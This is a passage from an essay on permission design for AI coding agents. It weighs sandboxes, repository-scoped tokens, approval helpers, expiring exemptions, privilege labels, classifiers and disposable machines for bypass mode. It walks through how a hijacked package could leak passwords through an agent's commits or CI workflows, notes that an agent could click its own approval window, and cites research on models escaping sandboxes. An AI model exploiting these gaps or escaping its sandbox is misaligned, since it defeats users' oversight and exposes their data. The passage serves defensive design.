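Suppose an attacker has taken over the package, and the new version steals data. The agent could stop npm from running installation scripts, but the tests will load the package and run its code anyway. Inside a sandbox without network access, that code can't send Ana's photographs to the attacker directly.

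Codex's default hardly restricts reading, so the malicious code could still leak a password indirectly by copying a password file into the project folder. If the agent then commits everything in that folder, the password will end up on GitHub in the pull request, where anyone can read it if the repository is public. The sandbox therefore also has to limit reading to the project and the tools needed to test it.

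An ordinary commit needs approval because Codex protects Git's folder inside the project. The protection is justified because Git can run scripts stored in that folder, and a malicious one could later run with Ana's full access. A small helper program outside the sandbox could make the commit, so that the folder stays closed to the agent. The helper would accept changes to the two files that list the project's packages and their versions, and ask Ana about anything else. If the new version requires changes to her own code, it would ask her once about those files.

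The same helper should hold the GitHub token, so that neither the agent nor the package can read it. GitHub can restrict a token to one repository but not to one branch, so the helper has to check the branch name, or Ana can set a rule on GitHub that protects the main branch. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes between letting an agent use a tool and controlling what the agent passes to it. That distinction matters here because permission to run `git push` is too broad if the agent can choose any destination.

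Opening the pull request may start a GitHub workflow that runs the tests again. The malicious package would then run on GitHub's computers, where Ana's sandbox has no effect. The workflow should have read-only access and no secrets, but the study of 447,000 workflows suggests that hers probably has more access than that.

Ana makes her main decision when she reviews the pull request, which she would have done anyway. Even with the limits, she may merge the malicious package and publish it on her website if she sees only a new version number.

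### Judging the proposals

#### A sandbox before prompts

A sandbox should come first, because it limits what a command can do even when neither a person nor a classifier flags it as dangerous. Microsoft's October announcement gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it can't edit that configuration, even if doing so would be the fastest way to finish.

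A sandbox has to let ordinary work succeed, or it will be dropped, as Fedora's strict policy was. Programmers can do much of their work inside Codex's sandbox. A sandbox may also have flaws. When Microsoft announced plans for small virtual machines with stronger separation, it cited research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

#### Access by choosing a file or account

Opening an agent in a project folder already works like this, since Ana chooses the folder and Codex may then write there. The same approach could work for online accounts. If Ana picks one repository in a window that GitHub controls, GitHub could give the agent a token for only that repository. When there are several minimal choices, *Incomparable Minima* recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves.

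This suits tasks that begin with an obvious object. It works less well when an agent discovers halfway through that it needs twelve more objects, and people may then pick the largest folder available, as the users of one Mac file manager do. An agent that controls the mouse must also be unable to click in the window where Ana chooses, because it could otherwise make the choice for her.

#### Exemptions with an end date

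End dates would work best on agents' credentials, because the service that issues a token can make it expire, much as Google could enforce its deadlines for old Android apps through its store. A service could also announce a date after which it will refuse tokens that cover a whole account. It would first have to offer narrower tokens, as Google offered other methods before it took away apps' access to text messages.

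A permission on Ana's own computer could expire too. Her rule allowing any Python command might be reasonable for an afternoon of resizing photos, but she is unlikely to remember to delete it.

#### Published lists of tools that ask for too much

Google's method of comparing each app with its peers would achieve little for GitHub workflows, because nearly all of them have too much access, so few would stand out. A useful list would have to be based on comparing the access each tool has with the access it uses. *Ajar* cites a precedent, the 2011 program Stowaway, which compared Android apps' permissions with the functions they called.

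People rarely read Android's permission list, but an agent can read a label every time it chooses a tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege* found that privilege labels reduced unnecessary choices of powerful tools in every model that made a measurable number of them, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked even better. Labels are therefore an easy improvement, provided that somebody other than the tool's maker writes or checks them. They don't protect against an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

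#### A classifier in place of the user

People have long let others judge software for them. Apple's reviewers examine one version of an app before its release, and Apple can remove the app later if the reviewers were wrong. Malware scanners work much faster and are best at detecting known malware. Both make mistakes. Apple's reviewers, for example, approved Path without catching that it uploaded users' address books. But most people couldn't judge software better themselves, which is also the best argument for using a classifier.

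Claude Code's classifier has a harder job than reviewers and scanners in some respects, because it judges a stream of new commands within seconds and nobody can undo a deletion. But unlike them, it has access to what the user asked for.

Johansson wrote in the Windows Vista years that only a properly informed user, and no software, could discern the intent of other software. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands weakens that claim, though most of the classifier's misses in real sessions came from errors about what the user had agreed to.

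A classifier is a reasonable substitute for the user's routine approvals, but a poor one for limits such as a sandbox or a ban on certain commands. An iPhone app that gets past its reviewer still runs in a sandbox, while a command that gets past Claude Code's classifier normally doesn't. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant prompts. Some companies add more protection. OpenAI's own setup has a compulsory sandbox and a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond it. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto sends its agents' MCP connections through a relay with its own checks.

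#### Bypass mode only inside disposable machines

If an agent runs in a virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project, Ana can let it work without permission prompts and delete the machine if something goes wrong. Microsoft sells companies a version of this setup, Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a separate computer in the cloud.

Deleting the machine doesn't undo what the agent did elsewhere. If Ana copies her unrestricted GitHub token into it, an agent in bypass mode can still delete her repositories, so the token has to be as limited as the machine. Enforcement is also difficult. An employer can forbid bypass mode on ordinary laptops, but on her own computer Ana can probably get around any check the agent's maker adds.

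### The case for an easy bypass

Willison defends bypass mode by citing the extra projects it let him finish. In *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, an Apple engineer argued more generally against blocking everything an agent tries to run. The engineer wrote that agents are most useful when they combine command-line tools in ways the user didn't expect, and that a person who blocks every such tool loses much of the benefit. A user who allows only commands listed in advance would lose some of that benefit for the same reason.

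Making the bypass hard to reach could also backfire. Someone who can't turn off the prompts for an hour may instead give Terminal access to the whole disk, and that permission will remain after the agent has finished. Others may switch to a competitor with no sandbox.

These are good reasons to let people work without prompts, but weaker reasons to let an agent read every file and use every account. Willison himself recommended bypass mode only inside a container or something similar, and the Apple engineer advised people to try agents in a clean environment. aaron_wu reduced interruptions from macOS by moving Google's agent into a virtual machine, which also made the agent more isolated. The risk doesn't always fall on the person who accepts it, since a programmer's token may give an agent access to an employer's systems or customers' data.

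The bypass should therefore be easy to use inside a disposable machine and require deliberate effort outside one. Android, for example, imposes a one-day wait for unregistered apps, though a programmer in the middle of a job would hardly tolerate a full day. Many people will keep typing `--yolo` unless starting a disposable machine with the project and its tools already inside is nearly as quick.
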